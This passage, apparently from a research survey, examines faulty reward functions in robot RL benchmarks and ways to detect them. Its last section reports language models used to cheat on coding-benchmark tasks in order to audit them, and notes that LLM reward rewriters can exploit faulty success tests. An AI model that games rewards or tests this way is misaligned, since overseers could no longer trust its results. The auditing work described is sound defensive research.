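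*FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in tests of a fast variant of TD3 on the Unitree G1 humanoid in MuJoCo Playground, another collection of simulated robot tasks. Under the existing reward, PPO learned a natural walk, but FastTD3 learned a gait with abrupt arm movements that was unusable on a real robot. The researchers added stronger penalties and then trained PPO on the new reward as well.

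| Training algorithm | Reward tuned for PPO | Reward tuned for FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Natural walk | Slow to train, and walks too slowly to be useful |
| FastTD3 | Abrupt arm movements, unusable | Smooth, stable walk |

Each algorithm looks better on its own reward. A researcher who tested both algorithms on only one of the rewards would find a clear winner, but the choice of reward would determine which algorithm won.

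Seo and colleagues report that FastTD3 trains humanoid walking policies faster than PPO, particularly on rough ground. For clarity, they used the PPO-tuned rewards in those comparisons. So in MuJoCo Playground, FastTD3 was ahead of PPO in return when trained with a kind of reward that had given it an unusable gait on the G1. The researchers acknowledge that episode return "may not capture the practical usefulness of learned policies".

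The original reward contained a design error if the jerky gait earned as much as the natural one, and PPO just happened to learn the natural gait anyway. If the jerky gait earned less, FastTD3 had failed to find the better gait. Seo and colleagues only hypothesize that existing rewards suit PPO because people tuned them with PPO. They judged the gaits by eye, on a single robot.

Their test on a real robot avoided part of the difficulty by using a Booster T1 with its arms, waist and head direction fixed. The policy controlled only 12 joints and could not swing the arms. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) later extended the method to humanoids with all their joints free.

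When researchers tune the reward separately for each algorithm to make the comparison fairer, the algorithms are no longer tested on the same task, and the result also depends on how long each team spent tuning. This gives an advantage to algorithms that train quickly. Seo and colleagues, for example, could retune their reward quickly because FastTD3 trains quickly.

### Good hoppers from wrong rewards

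In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the correct rewards in such recordings with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the correct rewards with their signs reversed. They then used five algorithms to train about 16,000 policies on recordings from Meta-World and from D4RL, a standard collection that includes Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

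With ATAC, one of the five algorithms, hoppers trained on wrong rewards often did much better than the policies that had made the recordings, and sometimes better than hoppers trained on the correct reward. They also stayed up longer, although none of the wrong rewards favoured staying up.

Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism. An offline algorithm has no way to test what happens outside its recordings, so many such algorithms assign a low value to anything the recordings don't cover. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so these algorithms give a low value to whatever would come after a fall and learn to avoid falling.

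A simplified calculation shows why this works even with reversed rewards. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the correct reward is 0.5 per step, and the algorithm assumes the worst possible reward, −1, for every step after the recording stops. The table gives discounted returns at γ = 0.99. In the last column, the algorithm treats a fall as a normal ending and assumes zero reward afterward.

| Reward in the recordings | Never falls | Falls at step 100, worst assumed afterwards | Falls at step 100, zero afterwards |
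|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, or random with the same average | 50 | −4.9 | 31.7 |
| Zero | 0 | −36.6 | 0 |
| Reversed | −50 | −68.3 | −31.7 |

If an algorithm assumes the worst possible reward after a fall, staying up has the higher return in every row. If it assumes zero reward after a fall, falling has the higher return under the reversed reward and ties with staying up under the zero reward. When Li and colleagues used wrong rewards, they removed the steps marked as terminal from the Hopper and Walker2d recordings. By this arithmetic, that choice matters because an algorithm that received those markers and assumed zero reward after them would have had an incentive to fall.

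Pessimism explains why the robots stay up but not why they hop well, since the reversed reward favours the slowest of the robots that never fall. The recordings explain the good hopping. In one of the Hopper datasets, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length, so a policy that imitates the long recordings also imitates the high-scoring ones.

The effect mostly disappears when good recordings don't last longer than bad ones. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, and policies trained there on wrong rewards mostly did no better than behavioural cloning, though that was enough for an expert's score when the recordings came from experts. Wrong rewards also did worse than correct ones on Hopper and Walker2d datasets that mixed many policies, because there were many ways to stay within the data and only some were good. Collecting more varied recordings, which is usually considered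 an improvement, made the reward matter more.

With wrong rewards, CQL failed almost completely on Walker2d, while ATAC generally did well on the Walker2d recordings where long episodes were good ones. Two algorithms can therefore get the same benchmark score with the correct reward even if one learned from the reward and the other mainly avoided behavior unlike the recordings.

On Meta-World, Li and colleagues made 110 recordings for each of 15 tasks, 100 of them by adding noise to a hand-written policy. ATAC and a similar algorithm generally matched or beat behavioural cloning whichever wrong reward they received, and beat it clearly on tasks such as pushing an object and inserting a peg. In a test like this, the choice between Meta-World's two reward functions might hardly affect the results.

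Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the correct one. They also propose a number for how much a dataset helps an algorithm that ignores the reward:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{reversed}}),\, 0\}}$$

*J*\* is the best achievable return, and the other three terms are the returns, measured with the correct reward, of policies trained on each wrong reward. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three policies gets 80, the bias is 5. If the worst policy gets 0, the bias is 1. With ATAC, the expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d have infinite bias because even the worst of the three policies reached the estimated best return. Those datasets therefore can't be used to measure how well ATAC uses a reward.

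### Human-written rewards as Eureka's yardstick

Researchers also use reference rewards as baselines for automatically generated ones. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the language model GPT-4 writes reward code for a robot task, PPO trains policies on it, and GPT-4 revises the code based on the training results. The paper reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

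The human experts were the researchers who had designed the benchmarks, and their rewards were the shaped ones shipped with the tasks. Ma and colleagues trained policies on each human reward and on Eureka's, then scored the policies by the task's own success measure, which was separate from both rewards. This measure was a quantity such as forward progress in nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator, and a success test in 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands.

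The 83% seems to include ties. According to the results section, Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 hand tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

For the Isaac tasks, Ma and colleagues put the scores on a common scale:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

"Sparse" is the score of a policy trained directly on the success measure. Suppose that policy scores 2, the human reward's policy 4 and Eureka's 6. Eureka's normalised score is then 2, because its gain over Sparse is twice the human reward's. If correcting an error in the human reward raised its policy's score to 6, Eureka's normalised score would drop to 1, even though Eureka's output had not changed.

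The scale is also misleading when a human reward is worse than no shaping. With scores of 0.5 for Sparse, 0.4 for Human and 0.6 for Method, the result is 1, which looks as if the method only matched the human reward, although it did better.

A win over a faulty reward is useful to anyone who needs a working robot, but it is weaker evidence that a language model designs rewards as well as an expert can. Some of the paper's results suggest that the human rewards could have been better. When Eureka started from a human reward, it produced a better one in every task tested. Its rewards also resembled the human ones least on the hardest tasks, where Ma and colleagues suspect that the human rewards are furthest from optimal.

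The conditions favoured each side in different ways. Ma and colleagues used PPO settings that suited the human rewards, but Eureka tried up to 400 rewards per task (five runs of five rounds, with 16 candidates each) and kept whichever did best on the success measure. The human designers may never have aimed at that measure alone. If they gave up some speed for a steadier gait, their rewards scored lower as a result. Ma and colleagues found a sign of this trade-off when a person used written comments to guide Eureka's rewards for a running humanoid. The resulting robot ran a bit slower than the one with the best score, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

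The success measures also have faults. Several don't match the task descriptions that GPT-4 received, which the paper's appendix prints beside them.

| Task | Description | Success measure as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Pour water from a kettle into a bucket | The spout is within 0.05 of the bucket |
| GraspAndPlace | Pick up an object and put it into a bucket | The object is within 0.2 of the bucket |
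| PushBlock | Push two blocks to their goals | 1 for both blocks, 0.5 for the left block alone, 0 for the right block alone |
| DoorCloseInward | Open a closed door | The door-handle distance is below 0.5 |

If the distances are in metres, as is usual, a robot passes the kettle test by holding the spout 4 cm from the bucket without pouring anything. All four door tasks have descriptions that contradict their names. The two door-closing tasks ask for a closed door to be opened, and the two door-opening tasks ask for an open door to be closed. The success measures mostly seem to follow the names instead, with a small handle distance for a closed door and a large one for an open door. (The exception is DoorOpenOutward, which has the same condition as the door-closing tasks, perhaps through a printing error.)

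A wrong task description doesn't affect every method equally. In a door-closing task, Eureka receives the success rate after each round of revision and can use it to infer that the door should be closed, even if the description is wrong. The paper also tested L2R, an earlier system that turns the description into a reward through a fixed template, without revising it. When the description is wrong, part of Eureka's lead over L2R could come from this feedback.

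*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* later compared six published systems of this kind with equal training budgets. REvolve did best on three of the four benchmarks, but there was no consistent order among the other five.

### When two algorithms face the same fault

A common defence of a faulty benchmark, which a user raised in the GitHub thread on Ant's missing contact forces, is that the fault is the same for everyone. To see when this holds, split each algorithm's return *J* into the part it earns by doing the stated task, *T*, and the part that comes from the fault, *E*. The difference between algorithms A and B is

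$$J_A - J_B = (T_A - T_B) + (E_A - E_B)$$

The ranking is correct if the fault adds the same amount to both returns, which makes the second bracket zero, or if the second bracket is too small to outweigh the first. Many of the recorded coding errors fall into one of these two cases. Pusher's delayed distance shifts the return by the difference between the first and last distances, which is nearly the same for any two policies that get the object to its goal. The contact penalty missing from Ant could change the gap between two algorithms' returns by at most 42 points, when the returns themselves are several thousand.

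Even when algorithms are compared using the same reward, code and version, a fault in the reward can change their ranking if one gains more from it than another. On HumanoidBench's crawling task, a robot that holds a perfect pose without moving earns up to 600. That can rank it above a robot that crawls at half the target speed and gets half the credit for posture, which earns about 500 (300 for posture and 200 for speed).

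A comparison of algorithms can also fail because a fault in the reward function hurts one algorithm's training more than another's. Meta-World's older rewards lowered PaCo's score on 50 tasks by 40 points but MOORE's by only 4, so a comparison using only those rewards would mostly have measured how well each algorithm handles unequal reward scales.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tasks for diagnosing imitation learners, includes a pair that isolates the bias towards long or short episodes that Kostrikov and colleagues described. In both tasks, the robot can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or leave and end the episode. The first task gives a reward of 1 for every step, and the second gives −1. A learner with a bias towards long episodes does well on the first task and badly on the second, regardless of what it has learned from the demonstrations, and a learner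 with the opposite bias does the reverse. Either task alone would test both learners under the same rules, but the two tasks would rank them in opposite orders.

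## How experts come to write faulty rewards, and which checks catch them

Few benchmark designers have explained how they arrived at their reward formulas, so the best evidence comes from researchers who watched other experts write rewards or asked them how they had done it.

### Thirty experts and a reward with four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people an hour to train an agent on a task much simpler than walking. The participants, from four US research universities, were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and a postdoctoral researcher. All had used reinforcement learning, done research on it or passed a course that covered it in depth.

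In the Hungry Thirsty task, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to be not hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The reward function has only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

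A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of the experts added shaping. Of the 30 experts, 16 (53%) submitted a reward that did not encode the task. That is, in at least one layout of the grid, the best policy under their reward kept the agent fed for less time than the best policy under the correct one. Most of these rewards failed only when food and water were far apart, and 25 of the 30 worked when the two were in adjacent corners.

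One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1.0 for being both. The algorithm maximises the sum of these rewards, so it can learn the wrong behaviour even though their order looks sensible. If the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids, the best policy is to drink forever and never eat. Walking to the food earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, eating until thirst returns earns about 10, and walking back hungry and thirsty loses 9. A trip that goes well therefore earns about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and on 61% of trips the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food. Standing at the water and drinking earns up to 0.3 per step.

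According to Booth and colleagues, the main cause of the invalid rewards was that experts judged how good each state was without considering how rewards add up over time. While working, 83% of the experts talked about how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Humanoid's alive bonus has the same flaw, because it adds up to a large total reward for standing still.

In the study, 22 experts tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had overfitted their reward to one learner, meaning that one of their discarded rewards did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. In the most striking example, the DDQN algorithm kept the agent fed for an average of 28 steps per episode with the discarded reward and 0.2 steps with the submitted one.

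The 68% is a generous count, because "clearly better" meant a gain of only four steps per 200-step episode and each submitted reward had several chances to lose. A separate experiment without participants gives stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well an agent learned the task from each, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The rank correlation between the two lists was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. When they changed the algorithm instead, using 107 rewards, the correlation was between −0.08 and 0.25. The humanoid reward that gave PPO a natural walk and FastTD3 an unusable one fits this pattern.

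The participants had an hour, much less time than a benchmark designer has, and some were students. But they had only four numbers to choose.

### Trial and error in published work

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found the same habit in published research. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars and examined ten closely, mostly by writing to their authors. All eight teams that described their process had picked some reward terms, then adjusted the terms or their weights until the car drove satisfactorily. Only one of the ten papers fully specified its problem by giving the reward function, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and the length of a time step.

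The error rates in these driving rewards may not carry over to benchmark robotics. A car crash can kill people, and a driving reward has to balance progress against safety, comfort, fuel and the law. The teams also wrote these rewards for their own experiments, whereas a benchmark reward has many outside users who might report a fault. But benchmark rewards are probably also designed by trial and error. Meta-World's developers, for example, adjusted their second set of rewards until PPO could learn nearly every task.

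Knox and colleagues object to this process because a researcher who tunes the reward is changing the problem to suit one candidate solution. They accept it when the designer is tuning a separate shaping reward, or when watching the agent changes the designer's idea of what the task should be. But they found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, and suspect that designers had removed any they noticed during tuning. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. Meta-World comes close to this by keeping its success tests separate from its shaped rewards.

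### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty rewards into three types by comparing the reward the designer wrote with the one the designer wanted. Their examples come from a traffic simulation, but many errors in robotics benchmarks fall into the same types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Traffic example | Robotics benchmarks |
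|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The reward measures the right things but misjudges their relative importance | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Humanoid's alive bonus; posture terms in HumanoidBench's crawling task; contact force in Assistax |
| Wrong concept | The reward measures something else in place of what the designer meant | Average speed instead of commuting time | Forward speed for walking; the height of a brick's bottom face for lifting |
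| Wrong scope | The reward covers only part of the relevant time or space | Speed on highways but not on local streets | LIBERO episodes that stop at the first reported success |

The boundaries between these kinds of error are not sharp. The arm that moved the table exploited a reward that ignored the table's position. That omission could be called a wrong weight, with the table's position weighted at zero, but Pan and colleagues class a similar case, a pandemic policy whose reward leaves out political cost, as a wrong concept.

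Coding errors do not fit any of the three types, which apply only when the code computes what the designer wrote. Ant's missing contact penalty has the same effect as a weight of zero, but the designer had chosen a sensible weight, and the repair was to restore the force readings. Undocumented changes do not fit either, because comparisons that mixed Meta-World's two sets of rewards would have been wrong even if both sets had been faultless. Faults in the simulated world, such as Pusher's weightless object, also fall outside the three types.

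Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards and trained learners of increasing power on each. In one case, the learner controlled cars merging onto a highway, and the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commuting time because the stopped cars never arrived.

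Greater power led to worse results on the true goal for five of the nine rewards: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the only one with a wrong scope. Nine cases are too few to show that a wrong concept is generally worse than a wrong weight, especially since the researchers chose how wrong to make each one. But the experiment shows that a faulty reward can pass a test with a weak learner and fail with a stronger one.

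### Tests with a known answer

Some checks don't require a trained policy. A researcher can test one reward term in a situation where the right answer is known, rank some trajectories (recorded runs of the robot) by eye and compare that ranking with the reward's, or hand-write a policy designed to earn reward without doing the task. The table shows how all three checks apply to errors from the benchmarks' history.

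| Error | Test of one term | Comparison with a person's ranking | Hand-written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant's contact penalty is always zero | Finds it | Misses it, because the effect is small | Misses it |
| Walker2d pays the alive bonus for the falling step | Finds it | Misses it, because the effect is small | Misses it |
| AntMaze moves the goal before checking it | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it, if the policy can reach the goal |
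| Meta-World's pick-place reward is 120 times too large | Finds it, if the test sets a range | Misses it | Misses it |
| HumanoidBench's crawling task pays for holding still | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Fetch arm moves the table | Misses it | Finds it only if the set includes such a run | Finds it only if someone thinks of it |

Testing a reward term takes a few lines of code. A test for Walker2d puts the torso at half a metre, below the limit for a fall, and checks that the bonus is 0. Every version before v5 would have returned 1. A test for Ant lets the robot settle on the ground and checks that the contact cost is above zero. A test for AntMaze places the ant on the goal and checks that the reward is 1.

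Researchers often recommend more general tests than this, which would have missed most of these errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises testing the environment and the reward separately before any training. Its sample test takes 100 random steps and checks, among other things, that the reward is a number of the right type, a check that Ant's zeros would have passed.

*HARBOR* (2026), a framework in which software agents set up robot training, has a stricter test. The reward must match its expected values during a trial run, and the separately logged terms must combine to give the total at every step. The second check would have exposed Pusher's effort entry, which was ten times too large, and the Ant entry that sometimes held the wrong cost. It would not have exposed the missing contact penalty, because the logged terms still add up to the total when one of them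 is wrongly zero.

Tests also need to be rerun whenever the simulator changes. Ant's reward code was correct until MuJoCo 2.0 stopped filling in the contact forces, and Pusher's arm hit its object until MuJoCo 3.0.0. These tests can't find design errors, because the expected answer comes from the designer's own formula. For example, HumanoidBench's crawling formula gives a motionless robot on all fours 0.6 per step, so a test that expects 0.6 passes even though the robot isn't crawling.

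### Does the reward rank behaviour as people do?

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward:

- It includes shaping that nobody has shown to be safe.
- It ranks two trajectories in the opposite order from people.
- It accepts more risk than people would.
- It pays for undesirable behaviour that trained policies have already shown.

The other four checks are warnings about missing terms, overlapping terms, design by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem. A paper fails the last check if it reports a return on "Walker2d" or "MT10" without giving the version. Only this check addresses undocumented changes, and it applies to the paper rather than the reward.

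To test how reward functions rank outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine driving rewards that allowed the calculation gave the car that crashed the higher return.

The two rewards that passed failed the test of risk. Suppose a gamble ends in a good outcome *C* with probability *p* and otherwise in a bad outcome *A*, and the alternative is a safe outcome *B*. The reward is indifferent between gambling and playing safe when

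$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

where *G* is the return. For the driving rewards, *B* is staying parked, *C* is arriving and *A* is crashing. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The most cautious of them would still have approved of a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver.

The same formula shows how strongly Humanoid's reward favors caution. Standing still for an episode earns 5,000, walking at 1 m/s earns 6,250, and walking at that speed but falling after 100 steps earns 625. Trying to walk therefore has the same expected return as standing still when the probability of success is *p* = (5,000 − 625) / (6,250 − 625), or about 78%. A robot that succeeds less often than that gets a higher return by standing still. That might be reasonable for a real machine, but a simulated fall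 does no damage, and most people would want the robot to try.

Comparing two behaviors can expose a faulty reward only if people widely agree on which behavior is better. Few would dispute that crawling slowly is better than holding a pose in a crawling task, so HumanoidBench's reward is faulty when it scores the pose higher. But people could reasonably disagree about whether a long run that ends in a fall is better than standing still.

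### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison of rankings into a single number. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the reward function ranks the same set by return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two agree:

$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

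*P* is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and *Q* is the number they rank in opposite orders. *X*₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and *Y*₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

In one example, a driving reward gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A 90% chance of arriving with a 10% chance of crashing is then worth 4, more than staying parked. A person would rank staying parked above that gamble but otherwise agree with the reward's ranking. The four options form six pairs, and the two rankings match on five and differ on one, which gives an agreement score of (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

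A much worse reward can get the same score. Suppose a person and the reward each rank 12 trajectories, one of which is an exploit that the person puts last and the reward puts first. If they agree on the order of the other 11, then 11 of the 66 pairs are in the wrong order, and the coefficient is (55 − 11) / 66, which is again 0.67. A strong learner would adopt the exploit, so the mismatched pairs matter more than the score. If the set omits the exploit, the score is 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that differ clearly in behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

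The coefficient depends only on order, so multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change it. This is usually an advantage, but it means the coefficient can't detect the unequal reward scales that damaged multi-task learning on Meta-World. In the broken AntMaze, every return is zero, so all the pairs are tied and the formula divides zero by zero, which would have alerted someone to the problem.

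Two small studies tested whether the coefficient helps designers. In the first, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a plot of the two rankings as well. The reference ranking in this study came from the task's true score, so it was more reliable than a human expert's ranking would be.

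In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem and used a person's preferences. Eleven other practitioners had to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must touch down on a pad. Six saw the coefficient after every change and five did not, but both groups could see the return of each example trajectory. Policies trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. With so few people, the averages are uncertain (standard errors of 18 and 20 points), and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042).

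Participants changed their weights many times, averaging 44 changes with the coefficient and 50 without it. Lunar Lander's own reference reward produced a landing on the pad every time, so even practitioners with a good tool did worse than the benchmark's designers. This success helps balance a record made up mostly of reference rewards that failed.

### Policies written to earn reward without doing the task

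A hand-written policy tests the reward without any learning, as the backwards hopper and the rocking robot did on HumanoidBench. The simplest such policy sends no commands, and running it would have revealed the FetchPush episodes that count as successes before the arm moves.

How much such a check catches depends on the behaviors it compares. For part of its study, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* screened new Meta-World rewards before training by checking that each scored an expert policy above a random one. The check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, and the researchers dropped it. A random policy almost never gets close to success, so it scores below an expert under nearly any reward. Most of the design errors on record would also have passed. HumanoidBench's crawling reward, for example, scores a proper crawl above flailing on the floor, and its fault appears only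 when the crawl is compared with holding the right pose and staying still.

*CriticHack* (2026), which studies rewards that a learned model assigns to robots from images, describes a more demanding comparison. Before training, a researcher runs the starting policy and labels the attempts in which the robot handled the wrong object. If those attempts earn more on average than the ones they compete with, the check flags the reward. In the studies where the check flagged the reward, training on the learned reward produced more wrong-object attempts than training on the true reward. In the other studies, it did not. The check works only if the starting policy already makes the mistake sometimes, so it would miss a reward that favors moving the table if the arm never bumps the table before training.

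Researchers who train language models to search for information use a similar method. *HERALD* (2026) treats the reward as a program and compares the reward for an honest answer with the reward for a version edited to break a rule. A robotics version might compare the rewards for a lifted brick and a flipped one. In both fields, the method can only test for violations that someone has already thought of.

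### A distance between reward functions

The most common check is still to train a policy and watch it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a sound reward looks bad if training fails, and that a bad reward can look sound if its fault concerns behaviour that never comes up in the test. For example, if people prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent will correctly choose A when it is available but will choose C over B when it is not.

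Their alternative, called EPIC, measures the distance between two reward functions without training anything. It first removes any potential-based shaping, the kind that leaves the best policy unchanged. Each reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for moving from state *s* to *s*′ by action *a* becomes

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where *S*, *A* and *S*′ are states and actions drawn at random. If shaping has subtracted a potential Φ(*s*) from the reward, the term −*R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) adds it back, and the other terms cancel the rest in the same way. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a sample of steps:

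$$D_{EPIC} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Two rewards that differ only by shaping or by a positive factor have a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, and exact opposites are 1 apart.

The random draws are a problem in robotics because they pair states that could never follow each other. If two randomly chosen positions of Ant are 5 metres apart, the reward formula computes a speed of 100 m/s. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for this because a learned reward can be inaccurate for steps unlike those in its training data.

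EPIC also ignores constants added to a reward. If the robot is upright in every sampled step, Humanoid's reward with the alive bonus is at distance 0 from the same reward without it, even though the bonus determines whether standing still is worthwhile. Rewards that differ by a constant are equivalent in tasks that never end, but Humanoid's episodes end when the robot falls.

EPIC's main limitation for finding benchmark errors is that it needs a correct reward for comparison. If the faulty reward is itself the reference, the distance is 0 and the error doesn't show. EPIC could still compare the released code with an independent implementation of the designer's formula, or an old release with a new one.

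### Closeness to the reference reward did not predict success

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used EPIC to test whether rewards get closer to the reference when language models revise them repeatedly. It covered four methods on ten Meta-World tasks and four Gym tasks, with ten runs of five rounds each. On Meta-World, the best rewards were about 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On the Gym tasks, the best were 0.3 to 0.45 away, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

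Further rounds did not reduce the distance overall. It fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task and rose in ten. Distance also had almost no relation to the trained policy's benchmark score. The rank correlation was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on the Gym tasks, though it reached ±0.4 on individual tasks.

This may seem to contradict a theorem by Gleave and colleagues, which says that training on a reward close to the true one costs little. If π\* is the best policy under the true reward *R* and π′ the best under the other reward, the loss is

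$$G_R(\pi^*) - G_R(\pi') \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert}{1-\gamma}\,D_{EPIC}$$

where ‖*R*‖ is the typical size of the reward and *K* is larger when the sampled steps cover the two policies' behaviour poorly. But under the theorem's own assumptions, no two such policies can differ by more than 2*K*‖*R*‖ / (1 − γ). The theorem therefore adds information only when the distance is below 2/16, or 0.125. The average distances in the experiment were all larger than that.

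There are also more mundane explanations. All the rewards were fairly close to the reference, so a correlation would be hard to detect. The researchers measured distance on steps from a competent policy, and two rewards that agree on those steps could still differ widely on the steps a policy takes early in training. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves a related result, that a learned reward with a small error on its data can still produce a policy that performs badly, mainly because training leads the policy into situations the data did not cover. EPIC also does not measure how easy a reward is to learn from, which matters a great deal when training is short.

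Resemblance to the reference reward is poor evidence that a new reward is good, and it can be a bad sign when the reference is faulty. For example, a repaired version of HumanoidBench's crawling reward would be further from the reference than a copy that kept the fault. The researchers did not measure distances between rewards on HumanoidBench, so nobody has tested this directly.

The same problem affects any method that evaluates its results with the reference reward. If that reward gives high returns for flailing, a system that writes candidate rewards and selects among them by reference return will tend to keep ones that produce flailing. The 2026 study of the alignment coefficient also used the task's reference return to score its learned rewards for Hopper. Policies trained on the learned rewards averaged about 1,011, against 2,540 for policies trained on the reference reward. A hopper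 that stands still for a whole episode also gets about 1,000, so readers cannot tell from the average whether the robot learned to hop from people's preferences.

### Language models that rewrite and audit rewards

Several systems from 2026 rewrite robot rewards automatically. *RDA* (2026) gives a language model the previous reward function and training statistics, and asks it to revise the code so that the robot succeeds more often. The prompt presents the environment's success condition as part of the task and doesn't tell the model to question it. If a LIBERO test accepts a misplaced object, a reward that helps the robot pass more often will produce more misplaced objects. Shaping rewards written by language models also have the usual weakness of those written by hand. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports that its generated rewards are generally not potential-based.

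Models can also rate the resulting behaviour from video, which might catch problems that a faulty score misses. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a model's ratings of clips with high benchmark scores differed from those scores by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human ratings differed by about 0.23. The benchmark score was again the reference, so errors in it could explain some of the difference. But the model also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people had to notice this and render the clips again. People also found inaccurate task descriptions.

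Checks on coding benchmarks are further ahead than those on robotics benchmarks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a project in which one language model tried to cheat on tasks, another repaired them and a third solved them. Of the 1,968 tasks, 323 (about 16%) were open to cheating. The maintainers of another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks in 404 hours of engineers' time.

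Nobody appears to have published a comparable search of the reward code in Gymnasium, Meta-World or HumanoidBench. The SWE-bench Pro work took about 33 minutes per task, and at that rate all 50 Meta-World tasks would take about 28 hours. Robot tasks would probably take longer, because an auditor has to produce a movement that exploits the reward, and a person may have to watch it to decide whether it counts as cheating. Meta-World includes a hand-written policy for each task, so an auditor can compare the exploit with an example of the intended behaviour.
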